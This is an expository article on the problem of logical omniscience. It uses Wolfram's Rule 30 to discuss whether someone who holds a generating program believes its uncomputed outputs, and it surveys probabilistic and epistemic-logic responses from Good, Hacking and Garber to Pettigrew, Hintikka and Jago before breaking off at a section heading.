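# Holding a program without knowing its outputs: the problem of logical omniscience

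## A program, its outputs and what it means to believe them

Logical omniscience is the property of knowing or believing every logical truth and every consequence of what one believes. A consequence is a statement that must be true if those beliefs are true, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Agents in the standard mathematical theories of knowledge and probability have this property, but people and computers don't, and since about 1950 philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have looked for theories that fit them better. The gap between the standard theories and real agents is easiest to see when an agent holds a generating program, which takes a starting state and produces the state of a world at every later step. A few lines of code then determine every fact about that world, but the agent may still know very few of those facts.

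### Rule 30

Rule 30 is a generating program for a very small world. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, introduced it in 1983. The world is an endless row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and at every step a new row appears below the last. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and on that cell's two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

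OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Three cells can form eight patterns, from 111 down to 000, and the rule turns these into the new colours 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. Those eight bits define the whole rule, and read as a binary number they make 30, which is where the rule gets its name.

Row 0 has a single black cell. The table shows the first five rows, each cut to nine cells, so the centre cell is the fifth digit.

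| Row | Cells | Centre cell | Cell updates so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 000010000 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 000111000 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 001100100 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 011011110 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 | 24 |

The centre of row 2, for example, has three black cells above it, so its colour is 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0. The pattern widens by one cell on each side at every step, so row k takes 2k + 1 updates, and reaching row t takes t² + 2t in total. Reaching row 10⁹ therefore takes about 10¹⁸ updates, or about 32 years on a machine that makes a billion updates a second.

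Only a diamond of cells between the seed and the target can affect the target, which halves the work, and a computer can update 64 cells at once. But the work still grows as t². In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered money for answers to three questions, one of which is whether a cleverer method can avoid computing the intermediate rows. He suspects that no method does much better than running the rule, which would make Rule 30 computationally irreducible.

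Some rules of the same size do have shortcuts. Replacing the OR with a second XOR gives Rule 150. Wolfram gives a formula for the column next to the centre of its pattern. With the lines numbered from 1, the cell is black if the line number, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. One line of arithmetic therefore gives the colour of the cell in row 10⁹. That row is line 1,000,000,001, which is odd, so its binary form ends in no zeros and the cell is white.

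Parts of Rule 30 have formulas too. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives one for the eighth diagonal of the pattern, counting the right-hand edge as the first. It combines three tests on the binary digits of the row number to get the colour at any row. But the centre cell of row t lies on diagonal t + 1, so finding the centre cell's colour in row 10⁹ this way would require the formula for diagonal 1,000,000,001. Nersissian stresses that a formula that takes little computation to evaluate may take a lot to construct.

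### Does the holder of the rule believe the answer?

Suppose someone has memorised the rule and the starting row, is certain of both, and has worked out nothing beyond row 4. Suppose also that the centre cell of row 10⁹ is black. Does this person believe that it is black?

One answer is yes, because what the person accepts about the rule and the seed cannot be true unless the cell is black. This answer relies on closure, the property that whoever believes some statements also believes whatever follows from them. Closure holds automatically in logics of knowledge built on possible worlds (complete, logically consistent ways things might be). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* states that an agent in such a logic knows every theorem and every logical consequence of what it knows.

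Philosophers have also defended weaker principles under the name "closure", and these give different results in the Rule 30 case. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* distinguishes several versions for knowledge. On the simplest version, if you know P, and P implies Q, then you know Q, so the holder of the rule knows the cell's colour. The classic version also requires you to know that P implies Q. The holder does not know that the rule implies black, so this version does not settle whether they know the colour. The dynamic version applies only if you competently deduce Q from P, come to believe Q by doing so, and keep your knowledge of P throughout. It therefore applies to the holder only after they have worked through the 10¹⁸ updates. Only the simplest version amounts to logical omniscience, and from here on "closure" without a qualifier means that version, for belief as well as knowledge.

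The yes answer is hard to accept because the person cannot tell you the colour and, if asked to bet on it, would do no better than someone who had never heard of the rule. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) discusses a related problem in replying to the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. Alan Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough about what to expect. He traced the objection to a false assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that when a mind meets a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". He granted that the assumption is often useful, but thought that people who forget it is false come to see no merit in working out consequences.

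Someone who answers yes can avoid that assumption by saying that to believe something is to be committed to it, and that a person can be committed to something without having it in mind. Much of the dispute is about whether the word "belief" can be used that broadly.

The opposite answer is no, because the person has not derived it. This fits what they can say and do. But by that standard they also don't believe the value of the centre cell of row 5, which they could work out in a few seconds: 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1. They have presumably never considered whether row 4 contains fewer than a hundred black cells, yet most people would say that they believed it all along. If we relax the demand for an actual derivation to include such cases, we need a place to stop, but getting from row 5 to row 10⁹ only takes more of the same operation, and no step is harder to understand than the one before it.

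A third answer is partly. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a person with no idea of the colour might reasonably hold a credence of about one half that it is black. There is even some evidence for the figure. Of the first billion centre cells, which Wolfram has published, 500,025,038 are black. (Counting the seed as row 0, that list ends at row 999,999,999, one short of the cell in question. The column alone does not give the next cell, which depends on the neighbours as well.)

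The difficulty is that coherent credences must obey the laws of probability, which require credence 1 in every logical truth. Someone certain of the rule and the seed can therefore have a coherent credence of only 1 or 0 in "the cell is black". Bloom and Demski illustrate this in *Logical Uncertainty* with the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 10¹⁰⁰). A credence of 0.5 that the digit is odd seems right, but logic fixes whether it is odd or even, so half of one's confidence goes to something impossible. Either the 0.5 is a mistake, which is hard to accept, or limited reasoners need some standard other than coherence.

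The last candidate is that a person believes a given output only if they could work it out in the time available. With a pencil and an afternoon, they believe the centre cell of row 5 is black and have no belief about row 10⁹. With a fast computer and a year, they may have both beliefs. This handles the easy cases well, but it makes belief depend on equipment and deadlines. Someone who bought a faster computer would seem to gain beliefs about distant rows even before using it.

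Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of schoolroom multiplication, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. The fastest method he cites for factoring an n-digit number into primes takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. Aaronson concedes that the definition fits some cases badly. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is formally inefficient, but in practice it would be much faster than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Computer scientists keep the definition because such cases seldom arise and because the classification hardly depends on the details of the machine.

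Rule 30 shows why the phrase "length of its input" matters. Simulating it up to row t takes work proportional to t², which is exponential in the number of digits in t. In the question "what colour is the centre of row 1,000,000,000?", the row number has ten digits, and each further digit multiplies the work by a hundred. The Rule 150 formula, by contrast, can be evaluated by reading the digits.

### Not knowing the input and not having done the sum

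Someone can have a credence of one half about both the Rule 30 cell and a coin toss, but what they are missing is different. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that you know. You might be unsure of the output because a coin toss you did not see determined the input. Or you might know the input but not have worked out what the algorithm does with it, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Uncertainty about the coin is empirical. Uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts you already have. Given enough time, you can resolve only the logical kind by thinking alone.

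Garrabrant and colleagues note that most real uncertainty is a mixture of empirical and logical uncertainty. For a simple example using Rule 30, suppose a hidden coin toss chooses between two starting rows, one with a single black cell and one with two black cells side by side. A person who sees the coin knows the starting row but still doesn't know the colour at row 10⁹. Someone who runs both cases without seeing the coin knows which colour each would produce, and if the colours match, they know the answer without knowing how the coin landed.

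Logical uncertainty can be removed by observation as well as by thinking, and a definition of it should allow for both. Anyone can look up the 87,653rd digit of pi in a table, or read a Rule 30 cell from the published list, instead of calculating it, though they then rely on whoever did the calculation.

### Questions that no run may settle

A finite run of the program would determine the colour of the centre cell in row 10⁹, but a question that a finite run can settle may still be impossible to answer in practice. Aaronson recounts an example from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. The problem is to decide whether a given mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system. The answer is computable, because a computer could try every string of up to n symbols. But with two possible symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length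 1000 alone, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended.

Other questions have no such bound, such as whether a given program ever stops. If it does, a long enough run will show this, but no run can show that it never stops, because the next step might always be the last. Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this halting question correctly for all programs.

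Rule 30 never stops, but its centre column might eventually become periodic, repeating some block of colours for ever. The first billion cells do not settle into a repeating pattern, but as Wolfram admits, the column could still start repeating after a trillion irregular steps. He found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then keeps a single colour for at least the next million. A run of repeated blocks would not by itself prove periodicity either, since the column might break the pattern later.

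A proof can establish facts about a program's outputs that simulation cannot. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that if the pattern starts from a finite, non-empty arrangement of black cells, no column settles permanently on one colour. So a person who has the rule's eight bits and such a starting row can learn something about infinitely many rows without computing any of them. The proof does not give the colour of the centre cell in row 10⁹. It also leaves open whether the centre column eventually repeats a block containing both colours.

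## Probabilities for facts that calculation would settle, 1950 to 1983

Coherent credences must satisfy three axioms: no probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. These axioms leave someone who knows Rule 30 no room for doubt about a cell they haven't computed.

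Suppose that A implies B. Whenever B is true, either A is true too or B is true without A. These cases exclude each other, and the first is simply the case in which A is true, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) is at most P(B). Now let A be "the rule and the starting row are as stated" and B be "the cell is black", and suppose the cell is in fact black. Someone with credence 0.9 in A must then have credence of at least 0.9 in B, and someone certain of A must be certain of B. The derivation holds whether or not the person knows that A implies B.

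The same goes for pi. A true claim about one of its digits follows from the basic principles of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so anyone certain of those principles must be equally certain of both. Yet when Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the googolth digit, he expects readers to give each candidate a probability of about 1/10. (Nobody could compute coherent credences for all of arithmetic, but the conflict already arises with a single digit.)

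### The betting argument

The best-known defence of the axioms is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. It treats a credence as a betting price. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain should pay anything under $7 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, and should sell the same ticket for anything over $7.

Suppose that A implies B, but a bettor has credence 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. A bookmaker sells the bettor a $10 ticket on A for $5.90 and buys a $10 ticket on B from the bettor for $4.10. The bettor is now down $1.80, and the final result depends on whether A and B are true.

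| A | B | Bettor collects on A | Bettor pays out on B | Overall result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | $10 | $10 | −$1.80 |
| False | True | $0 | $10 | −$11.80 |
| False | False | $0 | $0 | −$1.80 |
| True | False | $10 | $0 | +$8.20 |

The bettor comes out ahead only in the last row, which cannot happen because A implies B. De Finetti proved that a bettor is vulnerable to a guaranteed loss of this kind exactly when their credences break the axioms.

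The argument assumes that the bettor will trade at these prices on either side, in any combination, and cares only about the total winnings. Critics have attacked all of these assumptions. For uncomputed facts, though, the important point is that a loss counts as guaranteed if it happens in every possible world, whether or not anybody can foresee it. Suppose a bettor has credence 1/10 in each possible value of a remote digit of pi, and the digit is in fact 7. The bettor would accept $1.50 for a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is 7, and so would lose $8.50 in every possible world. But a bookmaker who has not computed the digit cannot tell that this is the ticket to buy.

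Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, shows that a 1998 argument by James Joyce, which concerns accuracy instead of money, rests on the same assumption. One way to measure the inaccuracy of a credence is to square its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The total inaccuracy of the bettor's original credences, 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.52, 0.72 and 0.52 in the first three rows of the table. Changing both credences to 0.5 would make the total 0.5 in every row, so the change reduces inaccuracy in every possible world. The original credences are more accurate only in the last row, where their total is 0.32. Both arguments therefore fail if the last row has to be taken into account.

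### Good, Savage and Hacking

The British statistician I. J. Good had already allowed for doubt about such facts. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, described probability as "the logic (rather than the psychology) of degrees of belief". He also held that a person's probabilities could properly change through thought alone. His example was chess. The rules determine whether White can force a win from a given position, so by the axioms the probability is 0 or 1. But a player who looks three moves further ahead may become much more confident of winning, although nothing on the board has changed. In later papers Good called such probabilities "evolving" and then "dynamic".

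In 1967 the American statistician L. J. Savage raised the problem as a difficulty for his own theory of probability, which he had based on people's choices between acts. A person who had to bet money on a remote digit of pi would need to compute the digit first to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt to do so would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

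The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year. He kept the form of the axioms but made them depend on what the person has established. A person need not give a logical truth credence 1 until they have learned that it is one. The addition rule applies once they have learned that two statements exclude each other, and P(A) must be at most P(B) once they have learned that A implies B. Hacking also rejected closure for knowledge, because someone may know two premises and how to use the rule of inference that connects them, yet miss the conclusion because they have never put the premises together.

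Hacking restored the last row of the betting table for anyone who has not yet found out that A implies B. He called a world "personally possible" for someone who has not ruled it out, and he required only that a person's bets avoid a loss in at least one of their personally possible worlds. Some of these are impossible worlds, descriptions that break a law of logic or mathematics. One of Pettigrew's examples is a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many primes.

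Pettigrew defends the change by arguing that to be rational is to do as well as you can, judged from your own limited perspective. The worlds that count when we call a choice irrational are therefore the ones the person choosing has not ruled out. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, which confuses being rational with being right. Counting only the worlds that are in fact possible is still too strict. The activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so there is no possible world in which Carmichael was a protégé of Ella Baker and Ture was not. But someone who has never heard of the name change is not irrational to bet as if there were.

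Pettigrew uses a small example to show how the constraints build up. A person has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, and has not noticed that C is "A or B". All eight ways of assigning true and false to the sentences are personally possible, and any credences are allowed. When the person notices that C is "A or B", this rules out four of the eight worlds. The credence in C must then be at least as high as the credence in A and the credence in B, and no higher than their sum. If the person then learns that A and B exclude each other, this rules out another world, and the credence in C must equal the sum.

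The probability axioms constrain credences at a single moment. Bayesians, who treat reasoning from evidence as the revision of probabilities, also need a rule for changing credences. The usual rule is conditioning, in which a person who learns e replaces P(h) with P(h given e), equal to P(h and e) divided by P(e). Hacking pointed out that the Dutch book argument for the axioms does not establish this rule. Conditioning also leaves unclear what a person should do after a calculation, when there may be no new observation e to condition on.

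### Evidence that everyone already knew

Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, showed this gap in 1980 with a problem about scientific evidence. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory can explain. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for over fifty years when Einstein found in 1915 that his new theory of gravity accounted for it, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if the evidence e is already certain, then P(e) = 1 and P(h and e) = P(h), so conditioning on e does not change the probability of the hypothesis h. On the standard account, the old observation therefore could not support the new theory.

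Daniel Garber proposed a solution in 1983. In his view, what raised confidence in the theory was the discovery that the theory entails Mercury's shift, which nobody knew until Einstein did the derivation. Coherent credences would have given that entailment probability 1 from the start, so Garber had to make room for doubt about it. For each pair of statements h and e, he added a new sentence, "h entails e", and treated it as a single unit with no internal structure, just like "it is raining". An agent can then give it any credence between 0 and 1 and condition on it when a derivation succeeds. Garber imposed one constraint to connect the new sentence to its parts:

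P(h and e and "h entails e") = P(h and "h entails e")

In other words, anyone who supposes that h is true and that h entails e must be certain of e.

Garber kept much of the assumption of logical omniscience. His agents still give credence 1 to every statement that a truth table would show to be a logical truth, including statements that contain the new sentences. A truth table for a statement built from 30 basic sentences has more than a billion rows. His agents can be uncertain only about entailments that depend on something beyond "and", "or" and "not", such as a derivation in physics or the output of a program.

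The output of a program makes a simple example. Let h be the hypothesis that a particular program is the generating program of the world, and suppose that an agent gives it a credence of 0.2. The agent has already observed e, but has not yet run the program far enough to see whether it outputs e. If h is true, the program must output e, because e is what happened. If h is false, suppose that the agent gives the program a 0.01 chance of matching e by luck. The agent runs the program, and it outputs e. The new credence in h is

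(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.2 / 0.208 ≈ 0.96

The agent's credence in e is 1 both before and after the run, and the agent has made no new observation of the world that h describes, so the rise in its credence in h comes entirely from learning what the program does.

The agent could not have counted on this rise, because before the run their credence that the program would output e was only 0.208. Any other output would have reduced their credence in h to 0. The average of the two possible credences in h, weighted by how likely each was, is 0.2, the same as before the run.

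The size of the rise depends on how surprising the match would be if h were false. If the 0.01 were 0.5, the credence in h would rise only to about 0.33, and if it were 1, the credence would stay at 0.2. It would be 1 if someone had written the program specifically to output e, since the program would then do so whether or not it generated the world. Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit to construct his equations, so their agreement with it could count in their favour.

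### Objections to Garber

John Earman objected in 1992 that Garber had shown only that learning an entailment can raise credence in a theory, not that it did so in Einstein's case. In the worked example, credence in h rises because of the values 1 and 0.01, neither of which comes from Garber's constraint. When e is already certain, the constraint puts no limit on the credence in "h entails e", because adding a certain statement to a conjunction never changes the conjunction's probability. An agent could satisfy the constraint and still become less confident in h on learning that h entails e.

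This gap closes if the agent is certain that the program will finish and give a definite output, which is a natural assumption for programs. If h is true, that output cannot conflict with e, so it must be e. The new credence in h is then P(h) divided by the earlier credence that the program would output e. This is higher than P(h) as long as P(h) was above zero and the agent was unsure that the program would output e. The assumption is harder to defend in Glymour's original case, because a physicist with a new set of equations may not be certain that they will give a definite figure for Mercury.

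Ellery Eells argued in 1985 that Garber's solution solves only part of the problem. Physicists today learn about Mercury's orbit and Einstein's derivation as students, and they still regard the orbit as evidence for the theory. They are already certain of both the observation and the entailment, so conditioning on either changes nothing. The agent in the example is in the same position the day after the run. Their credence in h is 0.96, and no further conditioning would reflect the support that e still gives h.

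Garber's defenders can reply that his account was meant to explain why confidence rose when it did, and that lasting support is a separate matter. Colin Howson tried to capture lasting support by removing e from what the agent knows and asking how much difference e would then make. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017), a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, describes Howson's attempt and finds that newer proposals still have the key problem in Garber's. It argues that how well a result tests the theory matters, and that the result's age does not. For programs, the 0.01 in the example largely measures how well the result tests the program, because it is the probability that a false program would pass the test. That probability stays the same after the agent has learned the result.

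Bas van Fraassen questioned in 1988 whether Garber's new sentences mean "entails", because the single constraint on them is too weak to give them that meaning. The statement "either h is false or e is true" also satisfies the constraint, and anyone who is certain of e is already certain of that statement, so they would have nothing to learn. More rules could tie the sentences to real entailment, such as the rule that if h entails e and e entails f, then h entails f. But an agent who obeyed enough of these rules would again approach logical omniscience.

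### Learning by ruling out worlds

Pettigrew's account helps with van Fraassen's objection because it treats the meaning of the new sentence as something the agent learns. Pettigrew agrees with Garber that the new sentence is necessary. An agent who had credences only in h and e, and was certain of e, could not represent the discovery by ruling out the world where h is true and e is false. The agent would already give that world credence 0, so ruling it out would not change any credences.

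Conditioning on a sentence cannot be the only way to learn, however. Suppose someone has credences in h, e and "h entails e" but has not grasped how the third is related to the other two. To grasp it, they must at least rule out the world where h is true, e is false and "h entails e" is true. None of their three sentences is false in that world and true in all the others, so they cannot do this by conditioning on one of them. If they add a fourth sentence that excludes the combination, they must then learn how it is related to the first three, so at some point they have to rule out a world directly.

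Pettigrew's rule for updating after this kind of learning is superconditioning. It assigns the personally possible worlds weights that add up to the person's existing credences, removes the worlds the person has ruled out, and scales up the remaining weights to total 1. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", then learns from a truth table that A and B are not both true.

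| A | B | A or B | Weight before | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | True | 2/12 | 0 |
| True | False | True | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| False | True | True | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| False | False | False | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The new credences are 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". Pettigrew proves that anyone whose updating plan does not fit this pattern is vulnerable to a set of bets, some made before learning and some after, that together lose in every personally possible world. A parallel result holds for accuracy.

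Pettigrew answers the objection that this only moves the problem, since people may fail to notice that a statement is true in all of their personally possible worlds, just as they fail to notice that it is a logical truth. He replies that the two cases differ because a world stays personally possible until the person's own thinking rules it out, and people realise when they rule out a world. For example, learning that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup rules out an England win only for someone who has already learned that there can be only one winner and that the two teams are different.

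A more serious worry is that Hacking's rules seem to excuse laziness, since they never constrain a person who never reasons. Hacking saw an answer in a theorem that Good published in 1967, and Pettigrew develops that answer. The theorem shows that people who will later face a decision should expect to choose at least as well if they first obtain free information and condition on it, and better if the information might change their choice. If the information has a cost, they should still get it when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

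The theorem also applies to information gained by calculation, which partly answers Savage. Suppose someone can win $10 by naming a remote digit of pi. With credence 1/10 in each candidate, a guess is worth $1 on average. Computing the digit first makes the $10 certain, so the computation is worth doing if it costs less than $9. It would be a mistake to skip a computation that costs $2, but not one that costs $50. By the same reasoning, a logic teacher has no excuse for doubting a law that they have proved a hundred times, while a beginner who would need an hour to check it may have a good excuse. Pettigrew concludes that logical omniscience is compulsory after all for an ideal agent that can calculate at no cost. Such an agent need not know every empirical fact, because it would still have to pay for observations.

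Comparing costs and gains also takes thought, which Pettigrew's inequality does not count. This hardly matters with one digit and one prize. In a harder case, working out whether a calculation is worth doing could take longer than the calculation itself, and an agent that first tried to decide whether to work that out would face the same problem again. This may be the kind of paradox that Savage suspected.

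Hacking's weakened axioms also allow any credence from 0 to 1 that the centre cell in row 10⁹ of Rule 30 is black, as long as nobody has computed the row, because black and white are both personally possible. A person who is 99 per cent sure that the cell is black breaks no rule, even though only about half of the first billion centre cells are black. Criticising that credence requires a standard for credences in facts that the agent has not yet worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues later tried to supply one with a betting test for limited reasoners.

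## Logics of knowledge that grant every consequence, 1962 to 2019

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed a logic of knowledge in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In its standard form, this logic lets people leave open only possible worlds, whereas Hacking, five years later, let them also leave open worlds that logic excludes. G. H. von Wright had begun the formal study of knowledge in 1951, but Hintikka supplied the interpretation that most logicians still use, in which knowing something means having information that rules out every world where it is false.

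The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. There may or may not be a hen in the yard, and there may or may not be a dog, which makes four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. Zoe hears clucking, so she can't rule out the world with both animals or the world with only a hen. These are her open worlds. She knows that there is a hen, because both of them contain one, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog. In general:

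An agent knows A if and only if A is true in every one of the agent's open worlds.

Suppose Zoe then learns that the dog is never out at the same time as the hen. This rules out the world with both animals, so by the definition she now knows that there is no dog. The model has no separate step in which she draws that conclusion, though this hardly matters with only one hen and one dog.

### From open worlds to omniscience

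The same omission produces logical omniscience in four steps:

1. An agent knows A, so A is true in all of the agent's open worlds.
2. A entails B, so there is no possible world where A is true and B is false.
3. All of the agent's open worlds are possible worlds, so B is true in all of them.
4. The agent therefore knows B.

Step 2 concerns only A and B, and it holds whether or not the agent has noticed the entailment. The agent also knows every logical truth, since these hold in every possible world. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, points out that even the brightest mathematician may know the axioms of set theory without knowing all their consequences. Many games would be pointless if a player who knew the position also knew the winning strategy.

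Suppose an agent knows a generating program p and its starting state, so that p generates all of the agent's open worlds. Suppose also that p outputs o at step t. This is a mathematical truth, provable by running p for finitely many steps, so it holds in every possible world. Each open world is therefore in state o at step t, and the agent knows that the actual world is too. If p fixes everything about the world, the agent has only one open world and knows every fact. By this standard, someone who has memorised Rule 30 and its starting row knows the colour of every cell before computing row 1.

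### Several kinds of closure

"Logical omniscience" can refer to several properties, and Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven. These four are enough to show how the properties combine:

| Property | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge of all logical truths | The agent knows every statement that is true in all possible worlds |
| Closure under known implication | An agent who knows A, and knows that A implies B, knows B |
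| Closure under equivalence | An agent who knows A knows every statement that is true in exactly the same possible worlds |
| Closure under conjunction | An agent who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B |

Each of these conditions looks weaker than full closure, but some pairs of them together imply it. Suppose that A entails B and that an agent knows A. Then "if A, then B" is a logical truth. An agent who knows all logical truths knows this one, so by closure under known implication they also know B. Logicians call an epistemic logic "normal" if it has both of these properties, and the standard systems are all normal.

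Equivalence and conjunction together also produce full closure. If A entails B, then A is true in exactly the same possible worlds as "A and B". An agent who knows A therefore knows "A and B" by equivalence, and so knows B, because knowing a conjunction includes knowing each part. In Rule 30, for example, if the centre cell of row 10⁹ is black, then "the rule and the starting row are as stated" is equivalent to the same statement with "and the centre cell of row 10⁹ is black" added. A logic without full closure must therefore lack at least one property from each pair. Hacking gave up closure under known implication.

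Some recent logics drop the rule that anyone who knows a sentence also knows every sentence equivalent to it. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, divide the content of a sentence into the conditions under which it is true and its topic. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, apply the idea to ignorance, using an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England could know that England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. He could therefore still be ignorant of the equivalent sentence "England can avoid war with France, and either it can avoid nuclear war with France or it cannot."

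In one of Kubyshkina and Petrolo's logics, an agent is ignorant of whether A is true if the agent does not grasp A's topic, or if A is true in some open worlds and false in others. Someone who has memorised Rule 30 understands what it would be for the centre cell of row 10⁹ to be black, and if their open worlds are all possible, the cell is the same colour in all of them. Neither condition is then met, so the logic does not count them as ignorant of the cell's colour. Topics can represent a missing concept, but this person lacks only the result of a calculation.

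### Omniscience as an idealization

Hintikka noticed the problem in 1962 but defended his rules. He took them to describe which combinations of statements a person can defend, and did not think that people know everything that follows from what they know. Suppose that B follows from something a person knows, but the person denies knowing whether B is true. If someone could show them that B follows, by an argument they would accept, persisting in the denial would be irrational. Hintikka called such a denial "indefensible".

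Roderick Chisholm objected that the denial may well be true, and that the criticism, if any, should be of the person's failure to draw the conclusion rather than their accurate report of that failure. Jago adds that the definition does not match Hintikka's rules in either direction. Almost everyone accepts that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time, but this is not a truth of Hintikka's logic. Conversely, some arguments are too long for anyone to follow, let alone accept, yet under the rules the person still counts as knowing the conclusion. For example, an argument that worked out row 10⁹ of Rule 30 cell by cell would have about 10¹⁸ lines.

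If Hintikka repaired the definition by requiring only that a proof exists, whether or not the person would accept it, the definition would just restate that B follows from A. It would give no reason to think that a person who knows A also knows B, which the defence was supposed to provide.

Another defence compares the logic to an idealized model in science. Yap takes this view in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, treating epistemic logic as a description of knowers rather than a set of norms for them. Perhaps logicians may ignore the effort of thinking in the same way that mechanics textbooks leave out friction.

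Stalnaker argued in 1991 that it is unclear what the logic is idealizing. Physicists who ignore friction can define it and add it back to their equations, but to add the limits back to a logic of belief, we would need to know what a limited agent believes, which is the question in dispute. People believe more than the sentences they have stored, but less than everything that follows from them. How much more seems to depend on how easily they can access the information. The idealization also removes the computation we want to understand, because a logically omniscient agent would have no reason to compute anything.

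In 2026, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discussed the same difficulty for Bayesian theories. A realistic theory would not assume that agents have instant access to all their information. Ideally, it would also avoid assumptions about how they store that information, but Schwarz is not sure that such a theory is possible. What people can readily access may depend on details of their minds that follow no simple pattern.

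### Worlds that only look possible

From 1984 onwards, computer scientists kept the possible worlds and added separate accounts of what an agent is aware of or can compute. Hintikka had by then changed the worlds themselves. In a 1975 paper, *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated*, he set out four claims that cannot all be true:

- An agent knows A if and only if A is true in all of the agent's open worlds.
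- Some agents know a statement without knowing everything that follows from it.
- A logical truth is a statement that is true in every possible world.
- Every open world is a possible world.

He rejected the last claim. People cannot follow up every consequence of what they know, so they may have to consider options "which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

One such world is enough for the Rule 30 case. Suppose again that the centre cell of row 10⁹ is black, and add an open world where the rule and the starting row are as stated but that cell is white. Under the same definition of knowledge, the agent still knows the rule, since it is true in every open world. But the cell is black in one open world and white in another, so the agent doesn't know its colour.

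It is less clear what an impossible world is. In the early 1970s the philosopher Max Cresswell suggested that it is a world where words such as "and" and "not" have different meanings. The sentence "it is raining and it is not raining" could be true there without anything impossible happening. Cresswell said that this doesn't show how a contradiction could be true, just as calling birds "pigs" doesn't show how pigs could fly.

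Jago replies that these are the wrong worlds to explain ignorance. First-year logic students can tell from a truth table whether a symbol has its usual meaning, so they could rule out all of Cresswell's worlds. They would then know every logical truth that a truth table can establish, but their exam results show that they don't. Similarly, a person who wonders about row 10⁹ is not wondering whether "black" means white. To represent that person's ignorance, we need a world where the words keep their meanings and the facts conflict.

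Hintikka relied on models developed by Veikko Rantala, which treat a statement as a game between two players who draw individuals from an urn. One player tries to make the statement true and draws for each "someone", and the other tries to make it false and draws for each "everyone". In an ordinary possible world, every individual is in the urn for every draw, but in some of Rantala's models individuals can go missing between draws.

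In an example adapted from Jago, Ann knows herself and Bob, Bob knows only himself, and nobody else exists. Evaluating the statement "everyone knows someone who knows everyone" takes three draws from the urn. The statement is false because Bob knows only himself, and he does not know Ann. But if Ann is missing from the urn at the third draw, the player trying to refute the statement must draw Bob, whom they both know, and the statement comes out true. An agent who can think only two draws ahead cannot tell this urn from an ordinary one, and so may treat the impossible world as possible.

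Jago has two objections to using these models. One is that the number of draws is a poor measure of ability. A mathematician who has just proved a theorem that takes ten draws can evidently handle ten draws. In the model, she would then know every consequence of her knowledge that takes ten draws or fewer, including results unrelated to her theorem. The other is that all the laws of "and", "or" and "not" still hold in Rantala's models, so agents know everything that follows by those laws alone.

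The second objection is decisive for programs like Rule 30. We could write out the starting row and the rule for each cell up to row 10⁹ using only "and", "or" and "not". The colour of the centre cell in that row would follow from this list by truth tables alone, so an agent who knew the list would know the colour, however few draws they could think ahead.

### Bjerring's dilemma

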